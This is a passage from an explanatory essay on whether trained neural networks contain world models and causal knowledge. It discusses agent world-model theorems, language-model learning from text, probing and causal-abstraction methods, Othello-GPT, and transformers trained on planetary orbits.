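A robot might push a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. If the robot achieves at least half the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 101, an observer can estimate this 0.7 probability to within about 0.09. If the robot achieves the best possible rate on these goals, the error is at most 0.065.

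The observer again makes the robot choose between two goals, and the robot's first move commits it to one of them. The first goal is for the door to open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, and the second is for it to open more than k times. A competent robot picks the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large, and it switches when k is close to 70.

Richens and colleagues also proved that no such guarantee exists for agents that aim only at the next state. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the agents did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. These results are encouraging, but the environment was tiny and randomly generated.

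Transition probabilities are limited causal information because they describe only the effects of the agent's own actions. A robot's state might include the air pressure and the position of a barometer needle. If pushing the needle isn't one of its actions, the robot can plan perfectly with a transition model that doesn't specify whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle changes the pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

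The theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. Even when an agent chooses at random, its choices reveal what it has learned about its environment, because it must favour the easier of two goals whenever the difference is large enough. For example, if the two goals' chances of success add up to 100 per cent and the agent's failure rate is 0.2, it must choose the easier goal more than half the time once that goal's chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. Estimates of the environment based on these choices are less accurate than for an agent that never randomises, and this result requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also proved that the agent needs to be good at a much smaller set of goals than the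 original theorem required.

Other researchers have repeated the conclusion without all of its conditions. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate software agents' environments, cites a 2025 proof of this kind as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models.

### Whether a recoverable model is inside the agent

Whether the theorems show that an agent has a world model depends on the definition. Richens and colleagues use the term for any sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems do not establish that an agent has a world model in the stricter sense of an internal representation that preserves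 the structure of the target system and that the network uses.

If the doctor had never heard of diseases X and Y and followed a printed sheet that lists when to prescribe, an observer could recover model A from her decisions just as easily. The sheet would contain the information about model A, but only for someone who also knew what the drug is worth to each kind of patient. No part of the sheet would represent a disease or the influence of one disease on another.

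She might also find the right decision for each new population by trial and error. Richens and Everitt's example allows for this, because the observer's method doesn't depend on how she reaches her decisions. Her decisions would then match the causal structure because her patients' responses did, and she could forget each population as soon as she left it. To conclude that she has learned the causal model, we must also assume that she gets the decisions right without retraining. Richens and Everitt make this assumption when they apply the theorem to agents.

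A network's success is harder to explain as a memorized list of decisions when there are many variables. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are about 200 trillion ways to force some to 0, force others to 1 and leave the rest alone, not counting mixtures of these interventions. No network could store a separate decision for each. A network that handled them all would have to compute its decisions from something far more compact, and a causal model is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to look for a causal model inside the network, but it doesn't prove there is one, since some other compact computation might produce the same decisions.

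Richens and colleagues say their method recovers the true dynamics of the environment, not the model, if any, that the agent uses to choose its actions. They also decline to make "deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows".

Even so, the theorems improve on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Both papers point out that the 1970 theorem proves much less than that. Under its definition, a policy counts as a model of the environment even if it prescribes the same action in every state.

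### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The theorems concern agents that already perform well. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that a network that never acts during training can still learn how to find out about causes, provided that it can act later.

Suppose a network is trained on records of a person solving puzzles. In each puzzle, the player tries several levers one at a time, sees which one opens a box, and then uses that lever to open more boxes. By learning to imitate the player, the network could pick up the strategy of testing each lever and then using the one that worked. In a new puzzle with different wiring, it could use this strategy to discover a causal link that was in none of the records. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because, although the network learned the strategy passively,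 its evidence about the new wiring comes from its own interventions.

This argument requires the network to learn that the player's later choices depend on the results of the earlier tests. If the second lever happened to work in most of the records, a network could instead imitate the player fairly well by always pulling the second lever. The experiments in the 2023 paper succeeded in several settings, particularly when the training included explanations in language. The paper leaves open whether the approach would work in environments where its simplifying assumptions don't hold. It also states that active learning can be much more effective, that confounding remains a problem for passive learners, and that further active training would probably produce more robust strategies.

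The paper dates from a time when people were asking what next-word prediction alone could achieve. The focus has since moved. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, for example, criticises research on language-model agents for concentrating almost entirely on choosing actions, and it trains models to predict an environment's next state. This training gives the network direct data on the results of actions, so it does not depend on generalising from someone else's way of experimenting.

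### Words as difference-makers

In *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), Pietsch argues that ordinary training on text already follows the logic of experiments, because language models learn by "variational induction". In this method, one varies the circumstances of a phenomenon and observes the effect.

His example is a living room with several wall switches and ceiling lights. A visitor flips one switch and a light comes on. If nothing else changed, that switch is relevant to the light. This is the method of difference, best known from John Stuart Mill. The visitor then flips another switch and the light doesn't change, so the second switch is irrelevant to it. Both inferences depend on what Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition: the two situations must agree in every circumstance that might matter, except the one under test. If the visitor flips two switches at once, or if someone in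 the hall flips a third at the same moment, the inference may be wrong. The oven switch may change too, because people already know it has nothing to do with the lights.

In a language model, the circumstances are the words so far, each with its position, and the phenomenon is the next word. Pietsch considers a training set with four sentences that each translate an English noun. The network has to predict the translation, which comes last. The sentences differ only in these places:

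| English noun | What the sentence calls it | Language of the translation | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | "word" | German | Hund |
| dog | "token" | German | Hund |
| dog | "word" | French | chien |
| cat | "word" | German | Katze |

A network that ignored the change from "German" to "French", or from "dog" to "cat", would get at least one of the sentences wrong and have a higher loss. A network that changed its prediction when "token" replaced "word" would too. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it gradually makes the output depend only on the words that matter. The network's units can also represent combinations of words. If x₁ is 1 when "dog" is present and x₂ is 1 when "German" is present, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both words are present.

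Pietsch finds support in how developers prepare training data. They collect text from as many fields as possible and usually delete repeated sentences, which makes sense if learning depends on variety more than on repetition. But a developer who thought of training as plain curve-fitting would also want varied data without duplicates, so these practices are only weak evidence for his account.

Without enough variety in its training data, the network can't learn which words matter. If it were trained only on the first sentence and one in which the English token "cat" translates to the French "chat", the new ending could be due to any of the three changed words. Pietsch replies that networks have to compress their input, which pushes them towards simple solutions. As with causal discovery in general, this helps only if the truth is simple in the same way.

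Oliver Buchholz and Eric Raidl instead hold that a network tests hypotheses during training, rejecting those that the data refute and choosing new ones partly for their simplicity. Pietsch objects that gradient descent never discards a bold conjecture and only adjusts the existing model slightly after each batch of data. He describes gradient descent accurately, but the dispute matters little to whether a network can learn causes, because a hypothesis-tester given the same text would have the same evidence.

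### From words to events

A network that has learned which words make a difference to the next word has not necessarily learned which events make a difference in the world. In "The barometer is falling, so tomorrow we can expect a storm", replacing "falling" with "rising" makes "storm" a much less likely ending, even though the barometer needle has no effect on the weather. The word for an effect can also come before the word for its cause, as in "The street is wet, so it must have rained."

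Pietsch responds to examples like these by arguing that, given enough data, training guards against spurious relationships. Suppose that rain always makes the street wet, and that people in raincoats are a sign of a wet street 95 per cent of the time. A network that can use both facts will do best if it relies on the rain alone, because relying even slightly on the raincoats would lead to errors.

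This works only because the cause in his example is also a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that the record of rain is right 90 per cent of the time, the raincoats are right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If it rains on half of all days, the street is wet with probability 0.68 when people wear raincoats but the record shows no rain. The network with the lowest loss will base its prediction on the raincoats whenever the two disagree. If someone handed out raincoats on a dry day, it would predict a wet street. Stained fingers can mislead the hospital's network in the same way.

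Pietsch's own analysis of the loss supports the same conclusion. He shows that the loss is lowest when the network's probability for each word equals the relative frequency of that word in the training text, given the relevant words before it. This frequency is P(Y | X), the quantity that Pearl's argument starts from. X makes the same difference to the prediction of Y in all three models of the previous section, although X affects Y in only one of them.

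The homogeneity condition is no better supported. Pietsch takes it to require that the words so far determine the probabilities of the next word, and that everything else is either irrelevant or already reflected in those words. He thinks the success of language models justifies this assumption in hindsight. Success at predicting text is good evidence that the words contain enough information to predict text, but not that two situations described in the text were alike in every respect that matters to an event in the world. For example, a writer who reports that patients on a certain drug recovered may not know or mention that doctors gave it only to the strongest patients.

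Variational induction as Pietsch describes it also doesn't distinguish causes from definitions. It would find the link between "dog" and "Hund", which is a matter of meaning, in the same way as a link between smoking and cancer. He regards this as an advantage for modelling language, where facts and definitions are often hard to separate. But a network that found a link this way would need something more to recognise it as causal.

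According to Pietsch, the structure that a network finds in text represents relationships in the world if the training texts are adequately chosen. Texts that describe the effects of actions would clearly help. Many people have written, for example, that moving a barometer needle by hand does not bring on a storm, that quitting smoking lowers the risk of cancer, or that patients on a new drug did better than those on a placebo. To predict such sentences well, a network has to continue "the needle fell" differently from "she pushed the needle down", so part of what it learns to predict is the difference between seeing and doing.

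Text can therefore provide information about interventions that a table of patients' records lacks, but only if someone has reported it. There are many such reports about tobacco but none about a drug that nobody has tested, so a language model could only extrapolate from drugs that people have tested.

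## What it means for a network to represent causal structure

The doctor who followed a printed sheet prescribed exactly what a doctor with a causal model of the two diseases would have, although no part of the sheet stood for a disease. To find out which doctor a trained network resembles, researchers have to work out what its internal states represent. Duede (2023) points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that people often confuse two meanings of "representation" in this context.

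A functional representation is an internal state that carries information and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. AI researchers and neuroscientists usually mean this when they call a pattern of activity in a network or a brain a representation. Philosophers of science usually mean a relational representation, which is a correspondence between parts of a model and parts of its target system. A street map, for example, corresponds to a town even when nobody is using it. Duede considers it trivially true that networks have functional representations. He asks how far they also represent their targets in the relational sense.

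### Duede's argument

Duede places scientific models on a scale from fine-grained to highly idealised. Scientists can say what most parts of a fine-grained model stand for. For example, a linear regression that predicts blood pressure from age and weight has one variable for each quantity. Most parts of a highly idealised model have no such meaning. Physicists have modelled flowing liquids with lattice gas automata, in which everything happens in time steps on the points of a flat grid. These models reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what liquids are made of.

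His argument runs as follows:

1. The numbers that go into a network and come out of it stand for states of its target system, such as a patient's age or risk of disease. So the network represents its target.
2. The network is a fine-grained model only if a large proportion of its hidden units and weights also stand for particular aspects of the target.
3. Nobody can check this directly, because no one can tell which high-level rules a network follows or how its weights carry them out.
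4. The indirect arguments that hidden units have such meanings either assume what they need to prove or rest on evidence that fits other explanations.
5. So scientists have good reason to treat networks only as highly idealised models.

Most of the paper defends the fourth step. One indirect argument relies on each layer building on the one before. The developers of ElemNet, a network that predicts formation enthalpy, a chemical property of materials, reported that its first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers responded more to interactions between elements. They concluded that it had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that each layer mathematically transforms the previous one, and that combining transformations is not the same as combining concepts. Similarly, a photograph of a painting of an orchard preserves information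 about the painting's contents, but it is a picture of the painting rather than of the orchard.

Others point to the visual cortex, where early layers detect edges and later ones detect combinations of edges. Duede replies that the visual cortex has roughly ten times as much information flowing backwards as forwards, while an ordinary image network has no such backward flow. He also distrusts saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a network's output. A map for a photograph of an eagle may highlight the beak, or it may highlight the blurred background that is common in wildlife photography. In either case, the map doesn't show what any hidden unit represents.

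A last argument is that the contents are spread across the whole network. Duede replies that no single unit would then have its own meaning. Retraining the network would also change what every unit contributes, so any match between a unit and the world would be an accident of one training run.

This argument is about what scientists are entitled to believe about networks in general. Evidence about a particular network could still justify a stronger claim, and interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have since found some. They now mostly study directions, which are weighted combinations of many units' activations, rather than single units. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became strongly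 active only when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, another language or a picture. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

This is much better evidence than a saliency map, because it shows both a specific match with something in the world and an effect on the output. It weakens Duede's fourth step for the states tested this way. It does not make the network a fine-grained model by his standard, which would require meanings for most of its parts. Templeton and colleagues found millions of directions using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. The items depend partly on the researchers' settings, and one broad item can split into several narrow ones. Williams, Oldenburg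 and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there may be no single correct way to divide up a network, just as biologists study both cells and organs. This is reasonable, but it means the list is not a complete inventory of what the network represents.

### A definition of a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a definition of a world model that researchers can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of a living room into an image, the first layers of a network turn the image into activations, and the remaining layers turn these into commands to the motors. The proposed world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if some simple function can read the position off the activations:

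g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here w is the state of the room, α is the camera, f₁ is the first part of the network, g is the function that reads the activations, and φ is the rule that assigns each state of the room a position on the plan. In practice, the two sides agree only approximately.

Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude uninteresting cases:

- The model is learned if no comparably simple function can read it off the input.
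- It is emergent if no comparably simple function can read it off the output.
- It is causal if it determines at least some aspect of the output, so that changing it changes the output in a predictable way.

The condition on learning excludes information that a network merely keeps from its input. If a patient's record lists smoking, for example, finding smoking in the hospital network's hidden layers would not meet the condition. The condition may also exclude the locations of places, which researchers have found in the activations of language models. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so Li and colleagues think it would take more work to show that the models had learned it. The condition on emergence excludes cases where the task forces the result, such as finding sentiment inside a network trained to report sentiment.

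The causal condition requires the network to use the model. A causal model is complete if nothing else about the activations affects the output. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete one in a system like ChatGPT, but small networks that do arithmetic may have them. Partial ones are easier to find. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing this neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. The neuron largely determined the tone of the text, but not which character came next.

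A network can perform perfectly without meeting this definition. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of all possible move sequences, and they would not say that it had a model of the game. The definition is therefore stricter than one that counts any model an observer can recover from behaviour. But it is lenient in another respect, because it requires a network to represent the current state of the world but not the results of actions, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. A network could therefore have a world model in their sense without representing any causal relation.

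### Why a successful probe is not enough

To look for a world model, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the quantity's value, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to predict the known values from those activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and the weights w and constant b are set during fitting. If the probe is meant to detect a feature, a positive result means it predicts that the feature is present. The researchers then test the probe on new inputs.

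Suppose one layer of the hospital's network has two units. The first is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and the second is 1 for patients with stained fingers. The later layers use only the second. A probe on this layer could identify the smokers perfectly, but the network doesn't use the information in the first unit, so setting that unit to 0 for every patient wouldn't change any predictions.

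This can easily happen in a real network. A layer may have thousands of units, and Li and colleagues observe that some linear function of so many numbers will probably match some simple aspect of the world by chance. If the probe is a neural network, it may also compute the answer from information that the original network never combined. Researchers often check for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success is no evidence that the original network learned anything.

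The choice of examples can also mislead. Beckmann and Queloz mention a probe for politicians. If all the examples without politicians are about landscapes, the probe may have found a state that represents people or politics rather than politicians.

### Causal abstraction

To find out whether a network uses an internal state, researchers change the state and see what happens to the output. Causal abstraction, developed by Geiger and colleagues, makes this test precise. Researchers write down a simple causal model of the computation the network is supposed to carry out, and match each variable to an internal state. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the variables and on the matching states always have the same results.

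Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we hypothesize that it computes (a + b) + c. Some state in the middle of the network should then represent a + b. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record that state, which should represent 9. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the same state with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

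An output of 12 does not prove that the interpretation is right. All three numbers rose by 3 between the first input and the second, so a state that stood for any two of them would give the same result. Recording the state from a run on (10, 0, 0) instead would separate the possibilities:

| What the inserted state stands for | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (10, 0, 0) |
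|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 1 |
| a + c | 12 | 12 |
| a alone | 9 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 10 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore repeat the exchange for many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction. A probe could not show that the network uses a + b, because it might find a + b in a state that the rest of the network ignores.

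Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small network on a similar task, adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. He trained it on 60 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got almost all of these right but did badly on the others, as a network that had memorised the answers would. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect. Its scores for the possible answers then followed a compact pattern that reflected the sum of the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues had earlier traced such a network's solution to an algorithm that turns addition into a series of rotations. So researchers can sometimes discover in detail how a network solves a problem, at least when the problem is this small.

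### The Othello-GPT experiments

The best-known evidence for a learned world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc can change colour several times, a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

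In 2022, Kenneth Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and three others trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it gave legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening move the team had left out of the training data. This opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games, so memorised games could not explain the result.

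The team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes made many errors, but non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The same kind of non-linear probe failed on an Othello-GPT with random weights.

To test whether the network used this information, the team kept the list of moves the same but altered the network's activations in the middle of a game until the probe read a different board, such as one with a single disc changed from black to white. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

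Because the linear probes had failed, it was unclear how much of the board state the non-linear probes were computing themselves. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt by training linear probes to look for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". These probes read every square with near-perfect accuracy. The labels matter because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move, and a linear probe cannot compute an either-or of this kind. Nanda and colleagues also repeated the interventions, for example by erasing a disc, and the network again predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

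Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended these findings by training larger and more recent language models on Othello. They found that models with different designs learned very similar representations of the board. This counts against Duede's suggestion that such representations are accidents of a training run. Each unit's role may well change from one run to the next, as he argued, while the overall organisation stays much the same.

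Othello-GPT doesn't rely only on its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that it seemed to use this representation less in the last few moves of a game, possibly because simpler rules of thumb take less computation when few squares remain. Other researchers also found that it uses brittle rules of thumb. Li and colleagues accept that a world model may explain only part of what a network does.

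### Othello-GPT as a case of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models. In conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects such concepts into facts and tracks how they change. In principled understanding, it has a compact rule that unifies many facts. They consider Othello-GPT an example of the second kind because it updates its representation of the board as the game goes on.

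Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. Jet streams appear in a climate model's behaviour, and a suitable program could detect them there, but no one would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Perhaps the board is present in Othello-GPT only in this way. Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. First, linear probes can read the board, so the network has organised it in a simple form. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, so plotting them in two dimensions roughly reproduces the grid. Third, altering the network's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts.

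The last reply is the strongest. A simple form makes a state easier to find but doesn't show that the network uses it, and a simulated jet stream might also be easy to read. Beckmann and Queloz say they did not test whether the network uses the grid-like arrangement. The 2022 team had found a weaker version of it even in probes trained on random linear combinations of the moves instead of the network's activations, so the method of analysis may produce some of it. The interventions avoid both problems, although changing a jet stream in a climate model would also change the weather the model predicts. The interventions show that Othello-GPT has a functional representation of the board that also corresponds to the board square by square. Whether this counts as understanding depends on how demanding a definition one uses. Beckmann and Queloz warn that Othello is a closed game with perfect information,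 and that success there doesn't show that a network could track the open, noisy world.

### A board state is not a causal law

When Li and colleagues call a world model causal, they mean that it affects the network's output, not that it represents causes. Williams and colleagues explain the difference by separating the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. Vehicles have causes and effects inside the network, whatever their content.

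In the adding network, the state for a + b causes the output to be 12, but a sum does not cause anything. The hospital's network is a clearer case. If it relies on stained fingers, some internal state will represent the stains, and changing that state will raise or lower the predicted risk of cancer. The state would pass every test of use, but the stains have no effect on cancer, so the network's causal link from stains to cancer has no counterpart in the patients. Conversely, something can represent a cause without affecting anything, as the sentence "smoking causes lung cancer" does in a closed book.

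The Othello-GPT probes found the positions of discs, which are facts about the current state of a game. A causal claim about Othello would be that placing a disc on a certain square turns over certain others. The network must compute the effects of this rule somehow, because the board can't be worked out from a list of moves without them. Its boards are also right when players choose their moves freely, so within the game it predicts the results of some actions. But the published probes did not show that the network represents the rule as such, and it may instead use many partial rules that together give the right board. Its input also can't describe other interventions, such as a player turning over a disc by hand.

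In Freeborn's view, a system understands a property of a target if it meets four conditions. It contains an adequate model of the target. This model tracks the property without memorising it. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model's terms to the target. Finally, the system can use the model to work out the property. Freeborn thinks that Othello-GPT meets these conditions for the state of the board.

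For causal understanding, the model must also preserve what depends on what in the target. Following Pearl, Freeborn proposes that it must track P(p | do(X = x)), where p is the property, not just P(p | X = x). He mentions this as a promising extension but does not develop it. He allows the model to represent these dependencies implicitly, so a network would not need a separate internal symbol for each causal arrow.

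The proposal gives a clear test in the case of a barometer. A network that predicts storms might have internal states for the air pressure and the needle's position. It should lower its estimate of the pressure and predict a storm when it reads that the needle has fallen, but leave both the estimate and the forecast unchanged when it reads that somebody pushed the needle down. A network that responded to both reports in the same way would fail, even if a probe could accurately read the needle's position from its activations.

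Researchers could also test for content about the direction of causation by exchanging states, as with the adding network. Suppose they trained a network on many small systems. In some, Y copies X nine times out of ten, as in model A from the section on observed data, and in others X copies Y, as in model B. The network first sees the results of a few interventions in each system and then has to predict others. If it does this well and some internal state stands for the direction of causation, inserting that state from a run on a B system into a run on an A system should have these effects:

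| Question about the A system | Normal answer | Answer with the state from B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of Y = 1 after setting X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of X = 1 after setting Y = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A state that passed this test would affect the output and carry information about which of two variables affects the other. The stain state and the Othello board state have been shown only to affect the output.

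### The triviality objection

All these tests depend on how researchers map a network's activations to the variables of a simpler model. If they can choose any mapping, they may be able to match almost any network to almost any causal model.

The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection of this kind in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure one chooses. Four pebbles form a family tree if one pairs them suitably and calls one pebble in each pair the "parent" and the other the "child". Someone who says only that some relation among the pebbles has the right structure has therefore said little more than that there are four of them. Similarly, a hidden layer has so many possible states that it is easy to find a correspondence between them and some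 causal structure.

Interventions test what the network does, but they don't solve this problem if the mapping can be any function, however complicated and non-linear. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, such mappings make causal abstraction trivial, because any network can then be matched to any algorithm. In the adding example, the mapping could pick an internal state that the later layers happen to turn into 12 and count it as "a + b is 9 and c is 3". Sutter and colleagues also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The interventions gave the predicted result 100 per cent of the time, although these models could not do the task.

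The most common reply is to allow only simple mappings. Li and colleagues include this restriction in their definition, and a linear function cannot pick out a convenient state for each case separately. But researchers have to decide what counts as simple, and if they allowed only linear functions, they would miss any variable the network stores in a non-linear form. This nearly happened with Othello-GPT, where linear probes failed until researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Sutter and colleagues conclude that once researchers give up linearity, they have no principled way to trade off a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

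Freeborn also counts the links between a model and its target as part of a system only if they are fixed when the system goes into use, operate automatically and contribute to what the system can do. An investigator who invents a mapping afterwards to explain a success has not discovered anything about the system's understanding. These conditions exclude the pebbles, since no one uses them as a family tree. Researchers still need probes and interventions to find out which internal states stand for what.

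Freeborn also offers a way to measure whether a description captures a real pattern. A hypothesis H about some data D is worth having only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L is the length of the shortest code for something. In words, stating the hypothesis and then whatever it leaves unexplained must take less space than listing the data outright. He applies this to what a network has learned, but it suggests a similar limit on mappings. A mapping that specifies a suitable state for every case is about as long as a list of the cases, so it explains nothing. The 64 linear probes for Othello-GPT are short by comparison with the enormous number of positions that they read correctly. The comparison still depends on a choice of code, although this matters less as the number of cases grows.

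Another reply appeals to what makes something a representation. Beckmann and Queloz cite philosophers who require that a state help cause the system's success at a task. Others add that training gives states their functions, much as natural selection gives organs theirs, because it keeps whatever lowers the loss. A network with random weights has not succeeded at a task or gone through such selection. By these standards, its states represent nothing, even if a clever mapping matches them perfectly to an algorithm.

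These replies make the objection much weaker for Othello-GPT, where simple mappings work, random networks fail and the network is good at its task. Claims about causal structure need more care, because with a free choice of mapping, one could match the same network to both model A and model B, and so read either direction of causation into it. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the mapping on some interventions and then using it to predict the network's answers about others. If a mapping to model A predicts those answers and an equally simple mapping to model B does not, the direction of causation they find reflects the network and not just their choice of mapping.

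## Tests on networks trained on orbits, weather and genes

Othello is a closed game with simple rules. Planets, the atmosphere and living cells are closer to the things people usually want causal knowledge about. Researchers can also check a network's predictions about them against Newton's laws, atmospheric physics and laboratory experiments.

### Planets and the force of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let him predict a planet's position but not explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, F = GMm/r², where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

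Newton's laws and a curve fitted to a planet's past positions give the same predictions for an undisturbed planet, but different ones after an intervention. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 with speed 1, in units where GM is 1, and a collision halves its speed. By Newton's laws, the planet moves into a narrow ellipse that brings it to about 0.14 from the sun. Someone using only the fitted curve would expect it to stay on the circle.

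In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and wrote the positions in each system as a sequence. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts every planet will stay where it is.

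Vafa and colleagues then examined the network's inductive bias, meaning the way it tends to generalise from a few examples. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose the quantities that determine a planet's future motion in Newton's theory, which are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these are the state.
2. Make 100 small datasets. Each pairs 100 points on orbits with numbers calculated from the state by a simple formula, and each dataset uses a different formula.
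3. Train a separate copy of the network a little further on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and measure, for each pair of orbits, how similar the copies' outputs are.
5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

The network's copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different Newtonian states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly identical states. If the network organised orbits by their Newtonian state, its copies would usually give similar outputs for orbits in similar states, as the oracle does.

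Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They next trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on a single mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple model that used the true state.

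A lack of information in the orbits does not fully explain the network's failure. The orbits contained almost no trace of the planets' masses, because a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration and the simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another. Even someone who knew Newton's laws perfectly could not have calculated the force from them. But in the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1. The network then had to work out only direction and distance, and it still failed. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses.

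The test is less conclusive about what information a network contains. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to Othello. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.62 out of 1 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer without this training scored 0.84. But when they trained both to predict whether black or white had more discs, the first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. Training on the game had given the first network useful information about the board, despite its lower test score.

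They suggest that such networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. One would expect this from training that rewards only the prediction of moves.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 the positions of planets and a few values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the other values were poor. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and the models are now out of date.

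### How other training choices changed the result

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to particular choices in how Vafa and colleagues built and trained the network. One was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treat the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe fitted to recover the coordinates from the network's representation of the bins had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

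Liu and colleagues used the raw coordinates instead. They also added random noise to the inputs during training, because otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The resulting network's model of orbits resembled Kepler's more than Newton's. When the network could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only with an R² of about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

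Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next = 2 × current − previous − GM × current/r³ × Δt²,

where each position is measured from the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that receives only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something like this pull. The experiment therefore doesn't show that transformers discover forces when left to themselves. It shows that the same type of network, trained on the same kind of data, can come to represent either the ellipse or the force, depending on how much of the past it can use.

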